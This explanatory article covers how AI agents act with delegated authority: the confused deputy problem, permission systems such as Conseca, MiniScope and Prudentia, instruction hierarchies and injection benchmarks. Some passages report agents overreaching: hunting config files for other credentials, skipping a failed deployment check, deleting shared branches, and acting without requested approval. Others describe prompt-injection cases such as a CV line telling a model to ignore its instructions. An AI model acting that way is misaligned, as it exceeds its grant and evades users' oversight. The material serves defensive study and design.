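# Authority and Data Flow in AI Agents: From a User's Goal to a Consequential Action

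## What it means for an agent to act with someone's authority

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model chooses and calls tools, step by step, to reach a goal that someone has stated in ordinary language. A tool is a function that the software around the model can run, such as a file search, a shell command, a payment or an email. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI*, sort tools into those that retrieve information and those that change something outside the agent. They also point out that programmers largely fix a conventional program's steps in advance, while an agent's model determines the steps during the task. Those steps depend on whatever text has reached the model so far.

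Almost all the resources an agent uses, such as a mailbox, customer records or a payment account, belong to a user or an employer, and the agent reaches them through access the owner has granted. Access control, a field decades older than language models, deals with who may do what to which resource. Its ideas apply to agents in many respects, but not all.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a small office task that raises most of the difficulties of acting with someone's authority. A user asks an assistant to prepare a report from approved records, have it reviewed, and send the result to Alice, a contact at a partner organisation. The assistant can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted analysis service, and a second agent does the review. The user has specified a goal, some sources and a recipient, and has left nearly all the decisions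 about how to do the task to the assistant.

### The agent loop

The model only turns text into more text. The harness, which is ordinary software, builds the model's context and carries out its tool calls. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The harness first assembles a list of items for the prompt. Some items define the available tools, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. Others are messages, each with a role: system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority. Software converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that index the model's vocabulary. The model then generates new tokens, which the software converts back into text.

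That text is either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request to call a tool. In Bolin's example, the user wants an architecture diagram added to a project's README file. The model emits a request to run a shell command that prints the file. The harness runs the command, appends the request and the file's contents to the prompt, and queries the model again. An agent can repeat this loop hundreds of times in one turn. In Codex, each new prompt begins with the entire previous one, until the conversation grows too long and the harness substitutes a shorter version.

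Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write the same loop as two lines:

aₜ ~ f(· | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

(Eₜ, obsₜ) = h(Eₜ₋₁, aₜ)

In the first line, the model f produces the next action aₜ from the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr of earlier actions and their results, and the memory M, which includes the system prompt. In the second, the outside world moves from state Eₜ₋₁ to Eₜ in response to the action and returns an observation, which is added to the trajectory for the next round.

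The first line has no separate slot for permissions, so the user's limits can affect the model's choice only as text in the prompt or the memory. In the second line, software outside the model sends the email. Any check that does not rely on the model's judgment therefore has to sit between the two lines. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, draws the classical conclusion that the model is an untrusted code generator and that software should validate its output before running it.

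Codex has limits of both kinds. The harness inserts a message that lists the writable folders and explains when to ask the user for permission. Separately, a sandbox restricts which files and network addresses the shell tool can reach. Bolin notes that this sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides. Tools from other suppliers, which usually connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP, an open standard for linking agents to tools and data services), must enforce their own limits.

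### Authority, permission, grant and approval

Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), which calls the entity that receives authorisations a principal and treats it as the unit of accountability. With agents, the principals include users, organisations, services and the agents themselves. Zhou and Zhang separately define several things that people usually just call "permission".

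*Authority* is all the resources a principal may reach and all the effects it may cause. A *permission* is one operation or access that a policy allows. A *grant* is the part of a user's authority that they hand to an agent for a task, under stated conditions and within the organisation's rules. An *approval* is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a designated reviewer, that allows one sensitive operation or widens the grant. For example, the user who wants the report might have authority over the entire customer archive and be free to email anyone, but the grant covers only the approved records and one recipient. Reading a particular record is a permission within that grant, and a reviewer's sign-off on the final text is an approval.

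Having access to a tool does not give an agent authority for every use of it. An assistant with an email tool, for example, can address a message to anybody. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) examined the public source code of three common toolkits for building agents (LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer restrict which tools an agent can call. None of them, by default, checks the values in a particular call against a policy before executing it, though developers can add that check themselves. A format check is not enough, because it will accept a well-formed account number that belongs to a thief. In a test with a mock merchant, Mellafe Zuvic passed LangChain a prewritten call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, and the standard code path executed it. Because the call was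 prewritten, the test shows what happens after a model goes wrong, but not how often models do so.

Zhou and Zhang identify four points in the report task where data or authority passes between parties trusted to different degrees. Each of these trust boundaries needs its own decision.

| Boundary | What crosses | What the grant has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Reading records | Source records, to the assistant | Access to those records |
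| Disclosure to a hosted service | Records, as input for analysis | Disclosure of that data to that service |
| Delegated review | The draft, to a reviewing agent | Sharing the draft with another principal |
| External release | The finished report, to Alice | This content, this recipient, and any approval the release requires |

Permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next, so an agent allowed to read a document may not be allowed to send it elsewhere. The hosted service is probably the easiest boundary to overlook, because sending it records for analysis looks like computation but also discloses them.

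### The confused deputy

The standard story about borrowed authority comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It concerns a compiler used about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler was in a directory called SYSX, which also held the company's billing information. Tymshare's engineers had given the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX so that it could record usage statistics in a file there. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user learned the name of the billing file and supplied it as the destination. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

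Hardy found a problem with each obvious fix. The compiler could not refuse files in other directories, because users had good reasons to send output there. It could not refuse all files in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. Refusing the billing file by name would leave every other sensitive file exposed. Tymshare added a system call that let a program state which of its two authorities it was using, but some applications soon needed more than two. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

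He concluded that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority apart. It was supposed to write statistics under its own licence and debugging output under the user's rights, but the system gave it no way to specify which authority it was using for each. In general, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a party who lacks it.

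Miller, Yee and Shapiro, in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003), attribute the problem to ambient authority, which they define as authority "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The compiler supplied only a file name, and the operating system checked the compiler's own permissions to determine whether to open the file. A capability, in Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary, is an unforgeable ticket that names an object and proves the holder's right to use it. (Mellafe Zuvic's "capability gates" are different: they restrict which tools an agent can see.) In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds one capability for the statistics file, and the user passes it another for the debugging output. A user who has no capability for the billing file cannot pass one to the compiler.

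Capabilities allow a program to avoid confusion, but confusion can still occur. Miller and colleagues give the example of a program that holds many keys and tries each one until a door opens. To stay safe, a program has to keep track of which authority it received for which purpose.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of *least privilege* also applies to the compiler. It holds that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. The licence broke this rule because it covered a whole directory when the compiler needed only one file. A narrower licence would have protected the billing file, but users could still have overwritten the statistics file, which Hardy notes also needs protection.

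*Complete mediation* means that the system checks every access to every object for authority. Tymshare's system did check the fatal write, and the compiler passed the check. But Saltzer and Schroeder also require a foolproof way of identifying the source of each request, which Tymshare's system lacked. The user chose the file, but the operating system identified only the compiler as the source of the request.

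### What changes with a language model

Least privilege depends on knowing what permissions a job requires, but with an agent, nobody fully knows this when permissions are granted. Zhou and Zhang observe that an agent may find a resource or switch tools only after it has seen intermediate results, so a grant must leave room for discovery while limiting the actions that follow. The permissions required may also depend on how the agent does the job. The assistant needs permission to disclose the records if it uses the hosted service but not if it analyses them locally, and the finished reports may be equally good either way.

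The second strain comes from the loop, where instructions and data arrive in the same text. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, compares this with databases. Attackers used to type database commands into web forms, and careless programs executed them. Parameterised queries fixed the underlying weakness by passing the user's input in a form the database engine can never interpret as a command. A language model has no equivalent. It predicts the next token from all the preceding text, and the role labels on messages influence the prediction but don't enforce a separation between instructions and data. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a system to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in their CV telling it to ignore its earlier instructions and approve them for interview. The model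 may act on that line.

*Prompt injection* is text in material an agent reads that gets the agent to follow an outsider's instructions. Specialists call this form indirect because the attacker has no direct access to the agent. In the report task, one of the retrieved documents might contain a request to copy the report to Bob. The assistant also looks up Alice's address in a trusted directory. Both texts are relevant to the task and enter the context in the same way. Zhou and Zhang distinguish them by the decisions their sources may influence. The directory provides evidence for a choice the grant already allows, whereas following the request about Bob would add a recipient, which only someone with the authority to widen the grant can do.

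Siu and colleagues base their definition on the same distinction. An indirect injection occurs when the agent follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In a direct injection, the text comes from an authorised user but conflicts with higher-ranking instructions, such as the operator's system prompt. On this view, the wording of an instruction is rarely enough to identify an injection. The same instruction to delete a file can be routine cleanup in one context and sabotage in another, so a filter that looks for alarming phrases will block legitimate work and still miss attacks. However, the definition is hard to apply in a running system because it requires knowing which input the agent was following when it acted. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that this has to be inferred from the workings of a neural network.

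Some attacks contain no instruction. Kim and colleagues list these separately as "malicious data injection", where an attacker plants a false value such as a wrong payment detail. If someone altered Alice's entry in the directory, the assistant would carry out the user's request but send the report to a stranger.

*Silent Egress* (2026), a study of agents that leak data after reading web pages, says that a traditional deputy, such as the compiler, is unclear about which principal it is serving, while an agent is unclear about what its principal intended. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and argues that developers can reduce the risk but may never remove it. The contrast with Hardy's repair supports his argument. Programmers could rewrite the compiler to keep two capabilities apart because its code already handled the two output files separately. A model that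 reads everything as one stream can't reliably keep track of such capabilities, so other software has to do it.

"May never" is a forecast, and training could prove it too pessimistic. David C's accompanying advice to constrain the system's actions with ordinary deterministic software seems sound either way. He also passes on a rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. Applied strictly to the report task, this rule would bar the assistant from emailing even Alice once it had read an outsider's document. Designers who want the assistant to deliver the report safely need a more fine-grained method, such as labels that record where each piece of data came from.

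### Overreach and honest mistakes

An agent can also exceed its authority without an attacker's involvement. Willison, writing in August 2026, treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems and worries more about prompt injection. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a permission system for the company's coding agent, attributes dangerous actions to four causes. The first two are prompt injection and a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. The third is overeager behaviour, in which the agent understands the goal but takes initiative beyond what the user would approve. The fourth is an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as a disposable test copy.

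Most of the examples from Anthropic's internal incident log are mundane. One agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching configuration files for other credentials. Another, after a deployment failed a preliminary check, retried with an option that skipped the check. In earlier incidents, which Anthropic attributed to overeagerness, agents uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a live database.

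An assistant might send Alice's report to Bob because a planted line requested it, because it added Bob unprompted when he seemed likely to find the report useful, or because it confused two entries in the directory. The tool call would be identical each time, and Anthropic reasons that the defence is therefore also the same, which is to block the action. A scanner for hostile text would find nothing in the last two cases. A confirmation prompt before every step might catch them, but people who face many prompts stop reading them closely.

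Blocking the right actions also depends on knowing what the user authorised, which a request can leave unclear. In one case from the log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code repository). The agent moved to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only local copies. In another case, a user typed "cancel my job". The agent looked through the jobs on the cluster, picked the one with the most similar name, and tried to delete it without finding out whose it was.

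## Turning a user's goal into a limited grant

When an agent misreads "cancel my job", software can stop it only by comparing the proposed tool call with a policy, a set of rules precise enough for a program to apply. The user has usually typed one sentence and written no rules, so a person or program has to turn that sentence into a grant. A mistake at this step carries through to every later check.

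People want different things from the same agent, so one policy written by the developer would not suit every user. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) gives the example of a rule that lets an agent send passport details only to recognised airlines. The rule would obstruct a customer who books through a specialist travel service, and would be too loose for someone who never wants an agent to share those details. Michael and Roesner therefore surveyed systems in which each user can have a different policy. They found 30 proposals by following citations from prominent papers, and read in depth the 21 that were in scope. They also tried five commercial agents.

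### Forms of policy

The 21 systems accept policies in several forms. For the office task in which an assistant prepares a report for Alice, they might look like this:

| Form | Example for the report task | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Natural language | "Use only the approved records and send the report to nobody but Alice" | A program cannot check it until something interprets it |
| Security labels | The records carry a mark saying who may read them | Users often label only their own request, not outside data or tools |
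| Fixed choices | "Always", "once" or "never" for sending email | There is usually no way to name Alice |
| Structured rules | Allow the email tool only if the recipient is Alice's address | The user has to learn a format |
| Code | A function that inspects each call and accepts or rejects it | The user has to be able to program |

The form that the user sees may differ from the form that the software checks. In nine of the systems, the software applies the user's policy exactly as given. Two translate it by fixed rules. In four, a language model compiles the user's words into formal rules, and in seven a model predicts the policy from the request or other context, so the user never states one. (One system offers several of these routes.)

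Compiling often goes wrong, even though it looks like the safer use of a model because the user has at least said what the rules are. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had a model translate 372 written access rules into Rego, a widely used policy language. With a single prompt, only 15.3% of the results compiled, met style checks and passed tests of what they should allow and refuse. In some dangerous failures, the model dropped qualifiers such as "for their team" or turned "the assigned nurse" into any nurse. When a rule prohibited something, the model produced a working prohibition only 37.5% of the time.

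Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy then split the job into steps. The model first extracts who may do what, to which resource and under what conditions. Software checks these parts against the organisation's own vocabulary before the model writes the code. Further software repairs and tests the result. The pass rate rose to 50.3%, and working prohibitions to 87.5%. A failed style check doesn't make a policy unsafe, so these pass rates somewhat overstate the danger. But a policy can pass every test and still differ from what its author meant.

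In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model fills in a small fixed template, and a compiler that uses no language model builds the policy from it. This rules out malformed policies, but if the model fills in the template wrongly, the compiler can still produce a valid policy with the wrong content.

### Conseca: predicting a policy from trusted context

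Prediction saves the user the most work, but anything in the context can influence the policy. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a framework in which a separate model writes the policy without seeing untrusted text. The developer decides what counts as trusted. The prototype was an agent that handled files and email on a Linux computer. Its trusted context included the username, the date, email addresses, and the names of files and folders, but not the contents of files or emails.

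The policy model receives this context, the user's request, and the tool documentation. For each tool function, it specifies whether the agent may call it, what conditions the arguments must meet, and why. Ordinary code then checks every call the agent proposes. If a call fails this check, the agent gets the reason and can try something else.

In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and respond to the urgent ones. The generated policy forbids deleting email and allows sending it only if the sender is Alice, the recipient's address contains "@work.com" and the subject contains "urgent". The policy is sensible but inexact. Its accompanying explanation limits recipients to people on Alice's work list, but the condition accepts any address at that domain. The policy would also block an urgent reply with the subject "Server down".

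Tsai and Bagdasarian ran 20 file and email tasks five times each. On average, the agent completed 14.0 tasks without a policy, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 with a fixed policy that blocked only deletion, and none with a fixed policy that blocked all changes. They also planted an email asking for messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to an employee. Without a policy, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to categorise email. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except one, where the user had told the agent to perform the tasks in urgent emails. The trial was small and used Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is several generations old, so the completion figures are weak evidence about current agents. The forwarding result is more informative because Conseca stopped the forwarding and the policy that blocked only deletion did not, with almost as many tasks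 completed under Conseca.

### MiniScope: calculating a small set of permissions

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions a task needs instead of relying on the model's judgment. The agent first submits a plan listing the calls it intends to make to services such as Gmail or Slack. These services already group their functions into scopes, the units of permission in OAuth (a standard that lets an app use someone's account without learning the password). MiniScope arranges the scopes in a hierarchy, ranking one above another if the first authorises everything the second does and more.

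Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not give the smallest total, because many calls have alternatives. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 functions can be reached through more than one branch of the hierarchy. Two calls might have different narrowest scopes but share another that costs less than those two together. MiniScope therefore solves an integer linear program, an optimisation problem whose variables take whole-number values:

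minimise Σᵥ cost(v) · xᵥ

subject to Σ xᵥ ≥ 1 for each call in the plan, summing over the scopes v that authorise that call

Here xᵥ is 1 if the grant includes scope v and 0 otherwise. By default, a scope's weight is the number of functions it authorises. The constraint ensures that at least one chosen scope covers each call. If the user has already granted some scopes, the solver fixes their variables at 1 and minimises the total weight of the scopes it adds. MiniScope then prompts the user to allow any new scopes once, for the session or always, or to refuse them, and it blocks calls that the granted scopes don't cover.

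Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent has permission to read the mailbox. If it adds the deletion to its plan, MiniScope has to request a broader scope, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

Zhu and colleagues also gave language models the same plans and asked them to choose the scopes. Proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the optimal scopes in 70–83% of cases, and two open-weight models did so in 20–34%. Human developers also request more access than they need. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 functions when its advertised actions needed 32, and the extra functions included changing and deleting email.

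However, a task may have more than one minimal grant. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For about 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft's tables, and 3.2% of those generated from Google's, there were at least two sufficient grants that could not be reduced, and neither contained the other. The problem may be more or less common in real workloads. To read project details in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, an agent can hold either a scope that authorises 286 functions, 144 of which change something, or a nominally read-only scope that authorises 565 functions, 61 of which change something. MiniScope would favour the first by default, although someone worried about damage might prefer the second. Xu recommends showing both to whoever approves the grant, which seems right because the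 choice depends on which risk that person cares about.

Scopes are also coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that they name a type of action, such as sending email, but not its particulars, such as the recipient. Once the user grants the email scope, MiniScope allows messages to any recipient. Zhu and colleagues accept this limitation because asking people to approve every recipient would overwhelm them. *Beyond OAuth* proposes PAuth, which derives permission for specific operations, including their arguments, from the wording of the task. In the paper's tests, PAuth allowed every legitimate task and blocked every malicious call. However, this approach depends on how the task is interpreted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that dividing a task into such operations can be ambiguous, and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for more than the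 user intended.

### Least privilege starts with the choice of plan

MiniScope takes the agent's plan as given. But a wasteful plan can need every one of its permissions, and then there is nothing for the solver to remove. Zhou and Zhang therefore argue that least privilege has to begin earlier, when the agent chooses how to do the task. They write the condition as:

π ∈ Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G

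Π_q(g) is the set of candidate plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q. A(π) is the set of permissions that plan π requires, and G is the set the current grant allows. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) that requires only permissions in G, so that A(π) ⊆ G.

In the report task, the assistant can plan to use either local analysis or the hosted service. Suppose the hosted plan also uses a wider dataset, and either plan would produce an adequate report.

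| Permission | In grant G? | Local plan | Hosted plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the approved records | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Read the wider dataset | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Send the dataset to the hosted service | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Share the draft with the reviewing agent | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Send the reviewed report to Alice | Yes | Needed | Needed |

The local plan satisfies A(π) ⊆ G and the hosted plan does not. If the assistant submitted only the hosted plan, even a perfect solver would request the two missing permissions. The user would then reasonably conclude that the report couldn't be written without them, although the local plan doesn't need them.

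The answer can change with the quality threshold. If the user wanted an analysis that only the hosted service could perform, no plan would fit the grant. The assistant could then ask for a specific extension, offer a less ambitious report or ask what the user wants. Sometimes no plan is clearly best, for example when one needs sensitive local files and another discloses less sensitive data to an outside company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans side by side with what each would require.

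Prudentia, a system described in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), lets an agent take policies into account as it plans. It builds on Fides, an earlier system that labels data as trusted or untrusted and checks the labels before consequential actions. Fides doesn't show the model the policies, so the model can run into restrictions it could have avoided. Prudentia includes the policies in the tool descriptions and shows the model the current label on its context. Untrusted text stays hidden behind a variable name until the model chooses to read it. Before doing so, the model is supposed to explain why it needs the text and list the calls it will make next.

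After an agent reads untrusted text, its later consequential actions normally need the user's approval. Prudentia can instead prompt the user to endorse the text, which relabels it as trusted. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email containing ten to-do items, each requiring a consequential action. The user can approve ten separate actions or endorse the email once. Endorsing the email saves effort, but it is risky because a user who overlooks a hostile eleventh item endorses that too.

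Kolluri and colleagues tested Prudentia on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks without human intervention, compared with 50.1% for Fides and 24.3% for an agent that needed approval for every consequential action. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many interventions as Fides (19.2 against 36.8 across all completed tasks) but completed slightly fewer tasks. Both models are old now, but the systems were compared using the same model, so the gain comes from the design. On WASP, a test of web-browsing agents, Prudentia needed no interventions and no attack succeeded, but the tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, which never required the agent to read the hidden text.

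### Gaps in research systems and products

Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the 21 research systems: little work for the user, policies with a formal basis, and deterministic enforcement, meaning checks that always give the same answer for the same call. Each aim appears in about half of the systems, and no system fully achieves all three. Prudentia comes close but still prompts the user often. AC4A also comes close and lets people write permissions in ordinary language, but it lacks a concrete formal basis. Michael and Roesner think a system could combine all three aims, since existing systems already combine various pairs of them.

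Users should also be able to change or revoke a permission later, but only six of the 21 systems clearly let them. Commercial agents generally do better, with exceptions such as Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, which offered no way to withdraw access to a folder from an existing session.

Michael and Roesner tested Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in both its chat and agent modes. They set up fresh accounts, connected a test mailbox or folder, and tried similar tasks under each available setting. The products mostly either repeatedly asked the user about individual actions or let a model decide, with little explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and the researchers found no way to give that approval in advance. Its agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser.

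The most troubling case was Claude's "Needs approval" setting. With this setting on, Claude created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed that the request was marked as not requiring approval. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July 2026. A draft does little harm, but a user who picks that setting expects to be asked. The automatic reviewer in Codex was more clearly disclosed and was off by default, although users could only switch it on for all tools at once. Michael and Roesner could not see how the products worked internally, and the companies may have changed them since the tests in May and June.

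### The objection to letting a model write the policy

Several of these systems use one unreliable model to limit another. The policy model might misread the user, or hostile text might steer it. The available defences handle steering better than misreading.

Keeping untrusted text away from the policy model helps prevent that text from steering it. Conseca does this, and *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) applies a similar idea to coding agents. Software compiles a predicted grant into a ceiling for the whole task before the agent sees any repository text or tool output, so instructions planted in the repository arrive too late to raise the ceiling. This protection can fail if untrusted text enters the trusted context. Conseca treats whatever the user types as trusted, but Zhu and colleagues point out that users may paste text from a web page into a request. Conseca's prototype also treats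 file names as trusted, although outsiders can sometimes choose them.

Limiting the policy model to trusted context also has a drawback. If the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the policy model cannot determine which actions to allow without reading that email. Any policy it generates is a guess that either blocks legitimate work or permits too much.

Because enforcement is deterministic, an injected instruction cannot make the checker allow an exception. But the checker will also enforce a mistaken policy, and it may miss harm that builds up over several permitted steps. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca would judge each email separately and so could miss a flood of them, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that a hijacked agent could deliberately combine harmless-looking actions. Conseca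 can show the user its policy and reasons before the task begins so that a misreading can be caught, but someone still has to notice discrepancies like the one between Alice's work list and her company's whole domain.

Staged grants reduce how much the user has to get right at the start. Zhou and Zhang propose giving the agent limited permission to explore, letting it use what it learns to find a plan within that grant, and treating any extension as a separate request. They suggest this as a research direction and have not tested it. In the report task, the assistant might begin with permission to read the approved records and look up Alice's address, but not to send anything. By the time it asks for more, it may have read hostile text, so the request could be the result of an attack. If planted text led it to propose Bob as a second recipient, the request would show Bob's name before anything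 was sent, but the user could still approve it without reading it.

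## How models decide whose instructions to follow

A planted line can lead an agent to propose Bob as a second recipient only if the model treats that line as something to act on. Developers train models not to do this, and the training works much better than it did two years ago. It still doesn't guarantee that a model will ignore the line, because of how text reaches the model.

### Rank as a learned habit

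Before the model runs, software joins the system, user and tool messages into one sequence of tokens, with reserved tokens to mark where each message starts and what role it has. The model then calculates a probability for each possible next token from everything that came before:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, x₂, …, xₜ)

The role markers are just some of the tokens in the model's input. They affect the output because the model learned during training what tends to follow them, but the words of a retrieved web page affect it too. No program compares the ranks of two messages and discards the lower-ranked one. An operating system, by contrast, refuses unauthorized writes to a protected file regardless of how the request is worded.

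A careful harness can guarantee that each piece of text has the correct role label. It stops outside text from containing a genuine role marker, so a web page cannot pass as a system message. However, only training makes the model follow these labels. When it doesn't follow them, the agent can obey an attacker's text over the instructions of its user or developer, a failure that Kim and colleagues list as "wrong instruction following".

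In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described a way to teach models the ranking. They put system messages above user messages and user messages above tool outputs, and built two kinds of training example. In the first kind, the lower-ranked instruction is compatible with the higher ones, and the model should follow it. For instance, they split a request for a 20-line poem in Spanish into parts, spread them over messages of different rank, and trained the model to write the poem that the whole request would have produced. In the second kind, the lower-ranked instruction conflicts with a higher one, and the model should answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked instruction. They put every instruction in a web page or tool result into this second group.

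After this training, GPT-3.5 Turbo resisted more attacks, including types that the researchers had excluded from the training data. It also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. We would expect both results from a learned habit, because it extends to cases that resemble the training examples, and nobody can predict exactly how far.

### Published orders of authority

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish the order of authority that they want their models to follow. OpenAI's is in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, which it last revised on 29 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In more detail, every rule and instruction has one of five levels:

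| Level | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Root | Fixed rules, which can come only from the Model Spec itself |
| System | Further rules from OpenAI that developers and users cannot override |
| Developer | Instructions from whoever builds the application |
| User | Instructions from the person using it, and defaults which that person can explicitly override |
| Guideline | Weak defaults that can give way to context without anyone saying so |

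When instructions at two levels conflict, the model should follow the letter and spirit of the higher-level one. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) gives two examples. The model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, because a hard safety boundary overrides the request. It should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the policy against abuse ranks below the user's request.

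Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the October text with its predecessor and found the order of authority essentially unchanged. In other edits that matter for agents, OpenAI made manipulation by third parties a separate risk category and added a note that the model should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden step or acting indirectly. But it also moved one principle, that a model should control and communicate its side effects, from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly set it aside. Mowshowitz regrets the move but reports a view that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

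Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, but Anthropic does not intend a strict ranking, because users keep some protections that operators cannot remove. Documents, search results and tool outputs are not principals, and Claude should treat any instructions in them only as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take their presence into account when deciding what to do based on what its principals want. Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue, but both companies' documents lead to the same answer on the planted line about Bob.

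OpenAI's position on outside text has become less absolute. The first Model Spec, from 2024, ranked tools below users. A passage Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec* told the model to treat instructions in quoted text, attachments or tool outputs as information by default. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), OpenAI clarified in October 2025 that a model can treat tool outputs as authoritative when this matches the user's intent and prevents errors or confusion. The latest Model Spec adds guidance on using conversations, memories and other context to work out what people want.

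An agent needs some exception of this kind, because a programmer who asks it to build a project by following the setup guide wants it to obey the guide. But the exception requires more judgment than the cruder, flat rule of 2024. The model has to decide whether the user meant to give authority to a particular piece of text, and an attacker can write text that appears to have that authority.

All this describes what the companies are aiming for. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, notes that OpenAI admits its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

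### Evidence and authority

Ranking inputs by role does not distinguish the directory entry for Alice from the document that contains an instruction to copy in Bob, because both arrive as tool results. Labeling the directory trusted and the document untrusted is not enough either. The document may be a good source of facts for the report. The directory may also list Bob's correct address, but that is not a reason to send him anything.

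Zhou and Zhang's distinction between settling a choice within the grant and widening the grant handles both cases because it ties trust to particular decisions. It also allows a user to give a source some authority in advance. For example, the user could let the assistant carry out whatever is on a manager's task list, but only within a limited set of actions.

A source whose answers are restricted still needs authority for any decision those answers control. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow in which a source must answer "yes" or "no" to whether a draft is approved for external release. The restriction prevents anyone from inserting an instruction to copy in Bob, but the one-word answer can still determine whether confidential data leave the organisation. Software can enforce the format, but the authority to release the draft must come from a grant to whoever is answering or from a decision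 procedure that the organisation has authorised.

The case also shows a gap in instruction-hierarchy training. Because "yes" is not an instruction, a model that ignored every instruction in a tool result could still accept the answer as a fact and send the draft, even if the answer came from a web page and not from the reviewer. Anthropic's constitution covers a version of this problem. If another agent passes on an approval that it has no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that someone approved, and check it when the action could do serious harm. In the report task, if the reviewing agent wrote that "the manager has signed off", the assistant would treat the note as a claim to confirm with the manager.

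To apply the distinction reliably, a system has to track where each piece of evidence came from and which decisions that source may influence. The model can try to do this as it reads, but it relies on the same learned judgment that an attacker is trying to mislead. Ordinary software can instead attach labels to the data and check them the same way every time.

### Measuring resistance

The usual measure of resistance to prompt injection is the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that produce the effect the attacker wanted. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti et al., 2024) set the early standard for measuring resistance in agents, with a collection of simulated tasks on which Kolluri and colleagues later tested Prudentia. Each test case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. As the agent works through the task with simulated tools, one of the tools returns data in which the testers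 have planted the attacker's text. Ordinary code, rather than a second model, then checks the state of the simulated world to see, for instance, whether money has gone to the attacker's account.

The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, and reported three figures for each agent:

- the share of user tasks it completes when nobody attacks
- the share of attacked cases in which it completes the user's task without also serving the attacker
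- the attack success rate

An agent that refused to do anything would score perfectly on the last figure but poorly on the other two. A weak model can also look safe because it lacks the ability to carry out the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues expected any fixed set of attacks to become outdated, so they designed AgentDojo so that others could add new tasks, attacks and defences.

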